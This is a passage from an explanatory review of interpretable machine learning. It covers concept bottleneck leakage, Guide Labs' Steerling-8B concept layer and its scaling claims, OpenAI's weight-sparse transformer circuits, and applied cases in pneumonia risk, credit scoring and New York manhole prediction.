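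They also blurred the body part that each concept refers to. This changed the predicted species in 19% of cases, but the concept embedding model's concept scores, which run from 0 to 1, fell by an average of only 0.034. Someone watching the scores would therefore have seen almost no reason for the change.

Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, proposed a way to measure reliance on the bypass. They replace the side channel's output with something that does not depend on the image, and count how often the prediction stays the same:

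independence score = images with an unchanged prediction / all images

If 600 of 1,000 predictions stay the same, the score is 60%. The paper gives a 95% margin of two points for this example, but its formula gives about four. During training, Debot and Marra also penalize any difference between the predictions with and without the side channel.

The experiments tested several designs on CelebA, a set of 200,000 celebrity photographs, and on pairs of handwritten digits that a model has to add. Models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on the side channel, even on the addition task, where knowing both digits is enough to work out the sum. With the penalty, users could choose how much accuracy to give up for more independence from the side channel. On CelebA, one linear model reached 84.75% with the penalty and 84.94% without it, and its largest weights moved from unnamed numbers to concepts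 such as grey hair. Both figures come from the most accurate settings of each kind, so the small difference doesn't show how much accuracy the model would lose if the side channel were removed altogether.

The digit task shows that a model can bypass its concepts even when they are sufficient. A linear model cannot always decide correctly from the digits alone whether they add up to 3, because score(0,3) + score(1,2) always equals score(0,2) + score(1,3), but only the first two pairs add up to 3. The same obstacle stops an additive model from computing parity. Linear models in the experiment were therefore either accurate through the side channel or very inaccurate without it. Models that applied a neural network to the concepts could do without the side channel, but their last step was no longer readable. A version with rules from a decision tree achieved nearly perfect accuracy and independence,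 so a readable last step can work when the concepts are sufficient and its form suits the task.

### Attempts to stop leakage

If a concept list is incomplete, a language model can write a longer one, but the results can be odd. Srivastava and colleagues found "loud music" among the concepts of an earlier image model, and De Santis and colleagues found "warm to the touch" in a list for photographs of skin. Automatic labelling also adds errors. Schmalwasser and colleagues argue that random labelling mistakes can cancel out, but consistent ones, such as always marking "sky" and "clouds" together, cause the network to learn the wrong concept.

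Srivastava and colleagues discarded concepts that an object detector could not find in the pictures. They also made the last layer sparse, so each class used five concepts on average. Their model, VLG-CBM, reached 75.8% accuracy on birds and 73.2% on ImageNet, apparently within a few points of a black box. De Santis and colleagues then replaced VLG-CBM's bird concepts with random words. Accuracy stayed near the black box's even when only one or two concepts contributed to each prediction. The method had searched for each concept only in photographs of the species to which the language model had assigned it, so learning the concept was almost the same as learning the species. When De Santis and colleagues labelled every concept in every photograph, accuracy fell to 69.1% with about five contributing concepts.

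Sparse last layers do make explanations more complete. Srivastava and colleagues deleted all but the five largest weights for each class on the bird data. This changed 0.12% of VLG-CBM's predictions, but 49% of those from an earlier model called LF-CBM and 81% from another called LaBo. A list of the "top five concepts" from either of those models would have omitted much of what determined the result. (How many concepts people can use is a separate question, which calls for experiments with people.)

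Sparsity controls leakage less reliably. With five concepts per class, a layer of random concepts reached 41.5% accuracy on ImageNet, far below VLG-CBM, but 68.9% on birds, well above the 53.5% that LF-CBM reached with named concepts. M-CBM beat its random-word version on birds when three to five concepts contributed, but the advantage disappeared at around ten.

Another remedy is to round every concept score to 0 or 1, which removes any information hidden in the decimals. Saralajew and colleagues found that, for an ordinary bottleneck on the bird data, rounding lowered the species accuracy available from the scores by only half a point, from 69.0% to 68.5%. Each species has its own pattern of 112 yes-or-no labels, so the rounded scores can still identify it. Training without the task loss helps more. In the version limited to 33-pixel patches, adding the task loss raised species accuracy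 from 43% to 55% but lowered the match with the concept labels from 90% to 71%.

Some leakage may be harmless. If the list of concepts is incomplete, a score for "curved beak" that also records how curved the beak is could improve predictions without misleading anyone. Saralajew and colleagues accept this, but argue that researchers should find out where extra accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts.

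### The network that computes the concepts

Even without leakage, only the last step of a concept bottleneck is readable. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that concept prediction remains a black box, and that researchers have no systematic way to check whether a network learned a concept as intended or from a chance association. In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) make the same point about neurosymbolic systems, where an explanation can follow the rules faithfully without explaining how the network produced the symbols. In the cardinal example, the birdwatcher can correct the score for black wings but cannot tell from the model why a shadow raised it or whether the next one will too.

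Limiting each score to a small patch makes this step easier to inspect, because a user can trace a score to the patch that produced it. Saralajew and colleagues did this for their 33-pixel model and found that scores often peaked in the wrong place. Scores for head concepts peaked near the head in 80% of cases, but scores for body concepts peaked near the body in only 18%. Training on the per-photograph annotations raised the body figure to 46%, but species accuracy fell from 43% to 25%.

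## Experiments on language models built to be interpretable

A concept bottleneck makes only the last step of an image network readable, and researchers who want readable language models face the same problem in much larger networks. Guide Labs, which develops interpretable models, has put a layer of concepts at the end of a language model with eight billion parameters. Researchers at OpenAI have tried to make a model's whole computation readable by removing almost all of its connections, but so far this works only in small models.

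Both designs start with a transformer, the usual architecture for language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them in a stack of layers. At each position, the last layer produces a list of numbers called the hidden state. The model then scores every token in its vocabulary by taking a weighted sum of these numbers, using a different set of weights for each token. Tokens with higher scores are more likely. The calculation is simple, but people can't interpret it because the numbers in the hidden state, like pixel values, mean little to them.

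### How Steerling-8B divides up a score

Guide Labs' model, Steerling-8B, represents its hidden state in terms of concepts before it scores the tokens. To prepare the training text, the company had a language model tag 44 million short passages, then grouped the tags into 33,732 concepts such as "state elections" and "Mediterranean cuisine". A smaller model then labeled about 11 billion passages with these concepts.

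The labels record which concepts occur in a passage but not where. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* explains that Steerling therefore estimates a probability for each token and combines them. If the probabilities for "dessert" in a three-token passage are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2, the chance that the concept occurs at least once is 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.64. Training pushes this number towards 1 if the passage has the label and towards 0 if it does not.

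No list of topics covers everything in a text, so the model also learns 101,196 unknown concepts, which have no names. Every concept has an activation between 0 and 1 and an embedding, a fixed list of numbers as long as the hidden state. The hidden state h is then

h = k + u + ε

Here k is the sum of the known concepts' embeddings, each multiplied by its activation, and u is the same sum for the unknown concepts. The residual ε is whatever remains.

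Suppose the hidden state has two numbers, (3, 1), instead of Steerling's 4,096, and the token "cream" has weights (2, 1). Its score is 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7. With invented concepts, the score might break down like this:

| Part | Activation × embedding | Result | Contribution to "cream" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known: dessert | 0.9 × (2, 0) | (1.8, 0) | 3.6 |
| Known: shopping | 0.4 × (0, 1) | (0, 0.4) | 0.4 |
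| Unknown concept | 0.5 × (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 |
| Residual | | (0.7, 0.1) | 1.5 |
| Total | | (3, 1) | 7.0 |

In the finished model, at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts contribute to each prediction, so a user would have up to 160 of these rows to look at, plus the residual.

### What the split guarantees

The contributions always add up exactly, but only because the residual makes up any difference. If someone replaced the embedding for "dessert" with random numbers, the residual would compensate and the total would still be 7. In normal use, the parts add up to the original hidden state, so Steerling gives every token the same score it would get if the hidden state went straight to the last step.

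The concepts therefore matter only if training has shaped the hidden state so that they can account for it. To encourage this, Guide Labs penalises activations that disagree with the labels, fits the unknown concepts to what the known ones leave unexplained, and penalises overlap between the two groups. It also randomly removes some of the residual during training so that the model cannot rely on it too heavily.

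The company measures the result with a figure it calls the concept contribution, which uses the size of each contribution and ignores its sign:

(known + unknown) / (known + unknown + residual)

In the example, known and unknown concepts together account for (4.0 + 1.5) / 7.0, or 0.79, of the prediction. Steerling-8B averages 0.876. That average includes the unknown concepts, which outnumber the known ones three to one, so it does not show how much of a prediction comes from named concepts. In the example, named concepts account for only 4.0 / 7.0, or 0.57.

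Ignoring signs can also hide cancellation. Suppose the known concepts add 5 to a score, the unknown ones subtract 5 and the residual adds 1. The concept contribution is then 10/11, or 0.91, even though the concepts cancel out and the final score equals the residual's contribution.

A more direct test is to delete the residual from the finished model. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the model's release announcement, reports that this had only a small effect on performance in several standard tests. The known and unknown concepts together therefore seem to contain most of what the model needs for those tests.

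There is also evidence that the concepts' names describe what the concepts do. Guide Labs had a language model rate how well the tokens each concept promotes match its name, and the ratings averaged 3.77 out of 5. The average was already 3.73 before a later stage of training that directly rewarded such matches. The known concepts also detect their topics in new text with an AUC of 96.2%. With 33,732 concepts, though, even a 1% false-positive rate would produce more than 300 wrong concepts for each passage.

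Even an accurate concept name may explain little. In an example from Guide Labs, a user asks the model whether to put all their savings into one stock. The model recommends diversifying, and the concepts that contributed most to part of its answer include "Risk and Danger" and "Investing and Capital Markets". An answer that recommended buying the stock would probably use the same concepts, so they identify the subject of the advice but don't explain why the model gave it.

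Any reason for the model's choice of concepts lies in the 32 transformer layers that compute the hidden state, and these are as opaque as in any other model. The technical report states that it does not claim people can understand the entire model. Guide Labs estimates which words in the prompt mattered by gradually changing each one from a blank to its actual value and adding up the effect on the output. Steerling learned to write by filling in blanks, so this method avoids the common flaw of starting from an input unfamiliar to the model. It gives each word a score but does not show the steps that led from the words to the concepts.

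### Whether the cost is a fixed offset

Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, described the penalty for adding a concept layer as a "fixed tax" that does not grow with the model. They trained small, medium and large models with and without the layer, and the accuracy curves on five standard tests almost overlapped. The models with the layer had no residual, so every prediction had to pass through the concepts.

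The 2026 technical report compares four families of models, some with as few as ten million learned numbers outside the concept layer. Two families write text from left to right, and two fill in blanks, a method called diffusion. One family of each kind has the concept layer and the other doesn't. For each family, Guide Labs trained models of several sizes with four amounts of computation and recorded the lowest loss. Loss falls as a model gives higher probability to the text that occurs. The concept models had slightly higher loss than the others at equal computation. The report plots this gap without stating its size and concludes that it is small and fixed.

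The comparison behind that conclusion covers a narrow range of compute. The listed budgets run from 6 × 10^18 to 10^20 arithmetic operations without the concept layer and from 10^19 to 3.09 × 10^20 with it, though Guide Labs describes the range as three orders of magnitude. The two ranges overlap by only a factor of ten. Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10^22 operations, and the comparison includes no ordinary model of that size trained on the same data.

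The gap wasn't quite constant either. According to the fitted curves, ten times as much computation reduces the loss of left-to-right models by 13% without the concept layer and by 15% with it. For diffusion models, the reductions are 11% and 15%. Guide Labs attributes the difference to the smallest models, where the concept layer takes up about 89% of the learned numbers, compared with 4% in Steerling-8B. Part of the improvement is therefore due to how poorly the smallest models with the layer performed.

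The penalty shrank over the range the company tested, which is evidence against the fear that it grows. But nobody can tell from these runs whether it would later level off, vanish or start to grow. The fitted curves imply that, with unlimited computation, left-to-right models would reach a lower loss with the concept layer (1.19) than without it (1.86). It would be surprising if a constraint lowered the loss, which suggests that the curves are unreliable far outside the data.

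Guide Labs used its small concept models to predict a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B. The actual loss was 2.72, so a company can plan a model of this kind fairly accurately. The test does not show how well an ordinary model would have done with the same budget.

The fixed offset also applies only to models with a residual. Guide Labs trained a model without a residual, with about 1.5 billion learned numbers, and its loss was worse from the beginning. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending from four options, it scored about 31%, compared with 36% for the version with a residual. Guessing would score 25%, so removing the residual lost almost half of the improvement over chance. The company kept the residual, partly because it was unsure how the performance penalty would compound in larger models. These results are hard to reconcile with the earlier claim that a design without a residual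 has a fixed penalty, but they are compatible with the test that deleted the residual from the finished model, because a model may need the residual to learn but depend on it less afterwards.

### Steerling-8B against other models

Guide Labs also compared Steerling-8B with models of similar size that other developers trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. Two of the seven tests are on mathematics, and the last column below shows the average score on the other five.

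| Model | Computation relative to Steerling-8B | Average of all tests (%) | Average without mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 | 61.8 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 2 | 48.2 | 64.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 2 | 49.3 | 64.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | 2 | 61.8 | 66.1 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4 | 67.3 | 76.9 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 5 | 60.4 | 70.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 16 | 60.0 | 71.1 |

The company describes Steerling-8B as within about 10% of these models on average, and its score is about 11% below their mean. The company also claims a lead over models trained with comparable amounts of computation. Steerling does outscore LLaMA2 and DeepSeek, but LLaDA, another diffusion model, used about as much computation as those two and scored ten points higher than Steerling. The lead over LLaMA2 and DeepSeek comes entirely from the mathematics tests, and Steerling comes last without them. Guide Labs gave Steerling a second stage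 of training with extra mathematical text, which raised its score on one of those tests from 14.0% to 44.4%.

These results don't establish how much the concept layer reduces performance, because the models differ in their training text as well as their design. Steerling was also trained with less computation, so some of its deficit would probably remain without the concept layer. The results do show that a model with a concept layer can be useful at this size.

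A drop in Steerling's test scores looked like a drawback of its interpretable design but turned out to have another cause. Its scores on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects, and WinoGrande, a test of pronoun reference, peaked about halfway through the main training run. The MMLU score then fell by roughly a quarter, and the WinoGrande score also declined. Guide Labs blamed its schedule for blanking out words, which by the end removed about 80% of them and left the model little context. When the company briefly continued training on the same text, the MMLU score rose from 29.8% to 41.6% with a gentler schedule but fell to 28.0% with the heavy one, which supports this explanation. However, the heavy schedule had looked slightly better in tests on a small model. The evidence for a fixed offset also comes from small models, so it could be misleading in the same way.

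### When interpretability is the training target

Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that the company's measures of interpretability improve with scale, and it separates the effect of model size from that of the amount of training text. Larger models recognise the labelled concepts better and keep known and unknown concepts more distinct. More text brings the tokens that a concept promotes closer to its name. A developer with a fixed budget therefore has to choose between these improvements. Model size and amount of text together explained 62% to 94% of the variation between models, while total computation alone explained 49% to 75%. However, a formula with more adjustable numbers will usually fit better.

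All of these measures concern the concept layer, and training targets several of them directly. One objection is that training on interpretability labels only rewards a model for appearing interpretable. The model could activate "medicine" whenever the labels include it, yet predict the next word using information in the residual, the unknown concepts or the exact value of an activation.

The technical report accepts part of this. It distinguishes causal faithfulness (correctly predicting the effect of changing a concept) from semantic faithfulness (the concept's name describes it correctly). Concept leakage, as found in image models, violates only semantic faithfulness. For example, changing a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender would still have the predicted effect on the scores.

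To limit leakage, Guide Labs sometimes replaces the model's own concept activations with the correct labels during training. In a test on a smaller model, the company phased this out early in one run and kept doing it half the time in another. The two models performed equally well on language tests, but the rating for how well concepts matched their names stalled near 2.6 in the first run and reached about 3.7 in the second. A developer who looks only at language performance can therefore miss that the concepts match their names much less well.

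Changing a concept and watching the output is a stronger check than agreement with the labels. Guide Labs added 72 concepts, one at a time, to a nearly finished model's hidden states and had another language model judge the resulting text, with scores from 0 to 2:

| Method | Presence of the concept | Quality of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the concept to the hidden states | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |

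Pushing the concepts clearly affected the text but also damaged it. Roughly a third of the less frequent concepts never activated, however strongly the researchers pushed them. Guide Labs then trained the model to respond to such changes, and the scores rose to 1.25 and 1.06. This made the concepts more useful as controls, but the check was no longer independent of the training.

### Removing most of the connections

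The OpenAI researchers worked on the layers that Steerling leaves opaque. Ordinary transformers are dense, meaning almost all of their weights (the strengths of the connections in the network) are nonzero. A concept can be spread across many units, and one unit can take part in many concepts. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units by letting the concepts overlap.

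Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code and forced most weights to be zero. After each update, the training program keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each part of the network and sets the rest to zero. If the weights are 0.9, −0.1, 0.3 and −1.2 and the limit is two, they become 0.9, 0, 0 and −1.2. A later update can make a zeroed weight large enough to be kept again. The limit falls gradually during training, and in the sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

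These models are still too large to read in one go, so Gao and colleagues looked for circuits, small parts of a network that can each perform one task. They wrote 20 tasks with two possible next tokens, such as closing quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, a pruning program learned which units to keep, balancing errors against circuit size. It held every deleted unit at its average value, so the unit carried no information about the particular input. For the same performance, the circuits were roughly 16 times smaller in sparse models than in dense models with similar overall loss.

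The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections, and it works like this:

1. An early layer computes two numbers for each token. One is high for any opening quotation mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later layer uses the first number to find the opening mark and copies the second number to the end of the text.
3. A positive number there makes the model choose a double mark, and a negative one makes it choose a single mark.

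A person can follow every step of this computation, which nobody can do for Steerling's hidden state.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the tokens so far, treating a high average as a sign of a nested list. Gao and colleagues predicted that this method would fail on long lists, because two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 over ten tokens but only 0.02 over 100. The full model did make this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. This is good evidence that the explanation describes the real computation, because the researchers used it to predict an error that had played no part in finding the circuit.

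Gao and colleagues examined only three of the 20 tasks this closely. They chose ones that looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's time. The bracket circuit's main components had 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers doubted that anyone could trace the circuit without knowing the task in advance.

With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero produced smaller circuits but also worse predictions. Larger models improved this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as equally capable dense ones. Steerling-8B's main training run took about 161,000 hours of processor time, so at that ratio a sparse model of similar ability would need 16 million to 160 million hours. Gao and colleagues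 think such models are unlikely ever to reach the frontier.

In a use of the method that needs less compute, the researchers trained sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with simple mathematical maps to translate between the two. They changed the number that represents the type of quotation mark in the sparse model. Translating that change to the dense model made it much more likely to produce the other mark. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect. Used this way, the sparse model is a kind of post-hoc explanation of the dense one, so its faithfulness would need separate testing.

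### Whether the circuits are real

A later replication tested the same approach on models trained on simple English stories. It largely confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits that look readable, though the advantage was weaker on one of its three tasks. It also found that pruning could produce circuits that did not match what the original model was doing.

One test used a nonsense task in which the correct next word was "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after a sentence about a woman. No ordinary text follows this rule, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The real task of choosing "he" or "she" took about ten nodes. Pruning can apparently assemble a new mechanism from the parts of a network.

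Another test used sentences about two people, where the model had to choose "him" or "her" to refer to the first. In the examples used for pruning, the two people always had different genders, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. When both people had the same gender, the full model still chose the right pronoun about 81% of the time, but many of the pruned circuits were almost always wrong. Those circuits had used the shortcut, while the full model must have been doing something else. In other circuits, individual units responded to different things before and after pruning.

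The replication set deleted units to zero instead of their average, which made circuits smaller and may also have made them less faithful. Its results are stronger evidence against the pruning method than against sparse training. They also don't undermine all of OpenAI's examples, since Gao and colleagues confirmed the bracket explanation on the full model. But the 16-fold reduction in circuit size was measured on circuits that pruning found automatically, and a small circuit with good scores may not be the one the model uses.

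Researchers can avoid this problem by studying individual weights without pruning. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) did this for a sparse model trained on code, a sparse and a dense model trained on stories, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense language model. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models could be explained individually, far more than in the dense models. The paper also counts zero weights as trivially interpretable. If only one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, that rule alone makes 99.9% of the weights interpretable, so the only informative figure is the share of nonzero weights that are interpretable. Explaining one weight also doesn't explain a decision, which may depend on many weights acting together.

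### Readable neurons in ordinary networks

Building an interpretable model from scratch makes sense only if existing models are hard to interpret. Two findings suggest that ordinary networks are easier to interpret than most researchers had assumed. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that most neurons are understandable. He estimated that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, if positive and negative activations count separately. Researchers at Anthropic found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

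If these results hold for other models, they weaken the case for both designs. Steerling has a concept layer because ordinary training does not reward readable internal numbers, but such numbers may develop anyway. Sparse training was meant to untangle neurons that mix concepts, and using 100 times as much compute for that is hard to justify if most neurons are not badly mixed. Neurons are also part of the model's own computation, unlike many post-hoc explanations.

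Cammarata's 90% is only an estimate for one model, and a neuron with one main job may also have minor ones that matter in particular cases. At that rate, 50,000 neurons in a network of 500,000 would lack a main job, and a reader would have to keep track of the other 450,000. Knowing what each neuron detects also does not show how the network combines these signals, because each neuron in a dense model may have thousands of connections. In the test of individual weights, dense models had far fewer readable connections than sparse ones, so sparse training may still be worthwhile for researchers who need to follow a computation from one neuron to the next.

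## Evidence from medicine, credit and other applied work

Medical and credit data should favour transparent models because hospitals and lenders usually start with columns that already mean something, such as a blood test or a missed payment, whereas a language model has to build its own concepts from raw text. Applied studies test this on records that organisations keep for their own purposes, which contain gaps and errors. Some of these studies also describe what happened when people read the model, which benchmarks do not.

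### Pneumonia and the asthma error

In the mid-1990s, researchers in a large American project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one data set they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, and on another they led by about 0.02.

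The researchers chose logistic regression anyway. A rule-learning program in the same project had found that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. This was true of the data because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment brought their death rate below average. But a hospital that used the rule to send people with asthma home would have endangered them. The team assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern, and knew several ways to correct it, such as removing the asthma column. But they worried because nobody could tell which other patterns of this kind the networks had learned.

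In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues returned to the second data set, which has 46 features and covers 14,199 patients, 11% of whom died. Like an EBM, their model sums one curve per feature and ten two-feature terms. The table gives its AUC and results for a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

| Model | Pneumonia (46 features) | Readmission (3,956 features) |
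|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| GAM without pair terms | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GAM with pair terms | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosting (LogitBoost) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

On pneumonia, both GAMs scored slightly higher than the black boxes. The test set contains only about 470 deaths, so chance could explain differences of a few thousandths. The table has no neural network, but if the 1990s networks beat logistic regression by 0.02, they would score about 0.86, the same as the GAM. The abstract of a later talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, also describes the two as equally accurate. The paper does not revisit the other data set, where the networks had beaten logistic regression by 0.09.

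Much of the GAM's lead over logistic regression came from the shape of its curves. Doctors had divided measurements such as age into ranges by hand for the logistic regression. When Caruana and colleagues gave the GAM the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01, most of its 0.014 lead.

The plots showed the asthma pattern again. They also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, which researchers on the earlier project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care. The curve for heart rate had an odd shape because 91% of patients had a recorded rate of zero and none had a rate between 40 and 120. Hospital staff had apparently entered zero for any normal heart rate.

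A doctor can correct the asthma term by setting it to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. This would probably lower the model's AUC, because the asthma patients in the test data, like those in the training data, had received intensive care. The dangerous model would then score higher on a benchmark than the corrected one.

A researcher could also have found the asthma error in a neural network by switching the asthma entry from "no" to "yes" for each patient and watching the predicted risk fall. Repeating this for all 46 features would not take much work. But a network can combine features in many ways, and this test would miss a pattern that appears only in, say, pregnant patients with a high temperature. The GAM has only 56 terms, so someone who has looked at every plot has seen every effect in the model, though they still need medical knowledge to recognise which effects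 are dangerous.

### Readmission with thousands of features

The readmission task is a better test of how models perform with many features. Caruana and colleagues trained models on 195,901 patients from 2011 and 2012 and tested them on 100,823 from 2013. The 3,956 features include laboratory results, summaries of doctors' notes and details of earlier stays. The GAM with pair terms and the boosted model were effectively tied, while logistic regression was 0.03 behind. Using many named features therefore did not require giving up accuracy here, at least compared with the black boxes in the table.

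It did make the model much harder to read. The GAM has 4,456 terms, and looking at each for one minute would take 74 hours. The paper instead shows the six largest terms for each of three patients.

Those six terms account for only about 30% of the first patient's increase in log-odds over the average. The patient's predicted readmission risk of 93% corresponds to log-odds of about +2.6, and the average rate of 8.9% to about −2.3. All the terms together therefore added 4.9, of which the six shown added 1.5. Four of the six count the patient's hospital admissions, just over different periods. According to the paper, the second patient's six terms triple the odds of readmission, but their sum of 1.54 multiplies the odds by 4.7.

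Caruana and colleagues acknowledge that six terms cannot fully explain a prediction, and estimate that fewer than 100 are usually relevant to a given patient. A doctor could review that many terms when a prediction seems strange, but not for every patient on a ward. By Lipton's definitions, the model is decomposable but far from simulatable.

### Credit scores before and after machine learning

Lenders have used transparent models since the 1960s. In a published comment on Breiman's 2001 essay, Bruce Hoadley of Fair, Isaac, the company now called FICO, described how its engineers built them. In a simplified example, they started with 24 numbers, a credit-card customer's bills and payments over 12 months. From these they computed hundreds of easily understood quantities, such as how many times in the last six months the customer had been more than two months late, and kept about 100. They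 divided the values of each quantity into about ten ranges and assigned points to each range. They also divided customers into about ten groups, each with its own scorecard, which made about 10,000 features.

Hoadley later tried a single large scorecard for everyone. Models using anywhere from 27 to all 36 of the available quantities performed equally well, so he used 27. This "Fat Scorecard" slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights that a colleague had built on the same data. None of the interactions he tried adding improved the result.

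The comparison is only an anecdote, because Hoadley gives no accuracy figures and concedes that other data might give a different result. Rudin considers it an early example of what her theory predicts, and quotes Breiman's reply that Fair, Isaac's method was an exception. Hoadley also did something rare and useful by testing the scorecard on customers from one, two and three years later. It beat a traditional, shorter scorecard every time. A typical scorecard had about 15 quantities, so even among transparent models, the more readable one did slightly worse.

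FICO itself published a much larger test in 2018. *An evolution in ML innovations that helps both lenders and consumers* compares the company's score with boosted trees and neural networks trained on the same sample of millions of credit files. The measure was the KS statistic, the largest gap between the share of defaulters and the share of other borrowers who fall below the same score. The best black box raised this statistic by less than 2%. FICO sells scorecards, so it had an interest in this result. It had also spent 25 years developing the predictors that all the models used.

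The scorecards took about 800 hours to build, compared with 40 for the boosted trees. Some of that time goes into constraints that prevent counterintuitive results. When FICO simulated people paying off credit-card debt, the boosted trees lowered the score in 9.2% of cases, while the FICO Score never did. Developers can impose similar constraints on boosted trees, but FICO tested a version without them.

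The constraints can also cause a loss of accuracy that appears to come from transparency. Among people with too little credit history for an ordinary score but some bad marks on file, boosted trees scored about 5% higher than the scorecard on the KS statistic. The gap almost disappeared when FICO removed the constraints from the scorecard, so most of it came from requiring the score to behave sensibly and very little from the additive form.

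Past decisions shaped the outcomes in credit data, as they did in the pneumonia records. A lender only learns whether people repay if it lends to them. FICO reports that four machine-learning models agreed about the kinds of applicants in the training data but made inconsistent predictions about riskier applicants, whom lenders had mostly turned away. A lender cannot tell which model is right from test data that also contain few of these riskier applicants.

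### The FICO challenge

In 2018 FICO also ran a public contest in which teams had to predict loan defaults and explain their predictions. FICO released about 10,000 applications for home-equity credit, each with 23 features. The outcome was whether the borrower fell at least 90 days behind on payments within two years, and about half of the borrowers did.

One team, which included Rudin, submitted a transparent model. In *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2018) explain that they expected most algorithms to perform about equally well because each of the 23 features already had a clear meaning. They note that entrants were asked for explanations, not a readable model, and that a company might prefer to keep its formula secret.

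The model makes a prediction in three steps:

1. It replaces each feature with a set of yes-or-no steps, such as "external risk estimate below 64" and "external risk estimate below 71", and gives points for each.
2. It sorts the features into ten groups, such as late payments or length of credit history, and converts each group's points into a separate probability of default.
3. It takes a weighted sum of the ten probabilities and converts that into the final one.

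The team also required certain points and weights to be zero or more, so that, for example, a longer credit history can never raise the predicted risk.

In *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021) compared this model with many others, testing each on ten separate parts of the data. The table shows the average accuracy of some of these models, with the original features and with the yes-or-no steps.

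| Model | Original features (%) | Yes-or-no steps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive model | | 73.8 |
| Logistic regression | 69.9 | 73.1 |
| CART tree | 70.2 | 71.2 |
| Random forest | 67.9 | 69.7 |
| XGBoost | 70.9 | 73.2 |
| Neural network, two layers | 68.4 | 73.1 |

The additive model was the most accurate, but it beat XGBoost by only 0.6 points, and each model's accuracy varied by about two points between parts of the data. Preparing the features made a bigger difference than choosing the model, raising the neural network's accuracy by 4.7 points and XGBoost's by 2.3.

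XGBoost's improvement is suspicious because its trees can already make cuts such as "below 64" on the original features. It may have fitted noise in those features that better settings would have avoided. If so, the comparison in the first column understates how well a black box can do with unprepared data. With the yes-or-no steps, the stronger models also had nearly equal AUCs. Logistic regression, XGBoost and the two-layer network all had about 0.80, and the additive model had 0.806.

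### Manholes in New York

Manholes can catch fire or explode when the insulation on old electrical cables breaks down. Rudin began working with the power company Con Edison in 2007 to predict which of New York's manholes were most at risk. The records were in poor condition. *Machine Learning for the New York City Power Grid*, by Rudin, Waltz and colleagues, reports that dispatchers had written "service box" in at least 38 different ways in their notes on past incidents.

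Rudin writes that boosting and support vector machines (another kind of black box) did no better than logistic regression on this task. In her earlier article on high-stakes decisions, she reports that algorithms differed in performance by no more than 1% on a fixed version of the grid data. She says that interpreting the results and reprocessing the data improved performance significantly, because power engineers could read the model and point out mistakes.

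Several of the problems would have misled any algorithm:

- Con Edison often added neutral cables, which carry no current, after a serious incident. A high share of them was therefore a sign of a past fire and not a warning of a future one, and the team could not use the feature.
- The codes that dispatchers used for the type of trouble did not match experts' judgments of how serious an incident was. The team had to estimate seriousness from the text of the notes.
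- In related work on other grid equipment, errors in recorded times made some consequences of a failure appear to come before it. The models made perfect predictions by detecting failures that had already happened.

These examples support Rudin's argument that readability can raise accuracy, but they do not measure the effect. She gives no figure for the improvement, and no second team spent the same time repairing the data using a black box. Engineers knew the grid well and might have found some of the faults by looking at the records directly. The team could also have trained a black box on the repaired data.

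A readable model may therefore be worth building even if an organisation ends up deploying a different one. FICO says its developers work in the opposite order, first building a black box to learn how accurate a score can be and then fitting scorecards that approximate that model.

### Whole hospital records and mammograms

Rajkomar and colleagues at Google reported in 2018 that deep networks trained on whole hospital records, including the text of doctors' notes, predicted deaths, readmissions and long stays more accurately than the short scores hospitals commonly used. Those scores rely on a handful of measurements, so they differed from the networks in the amount of information used as well as the type of model. A regression model that used many more features from the same records than the scores did came much closer to the networks' accuracy.

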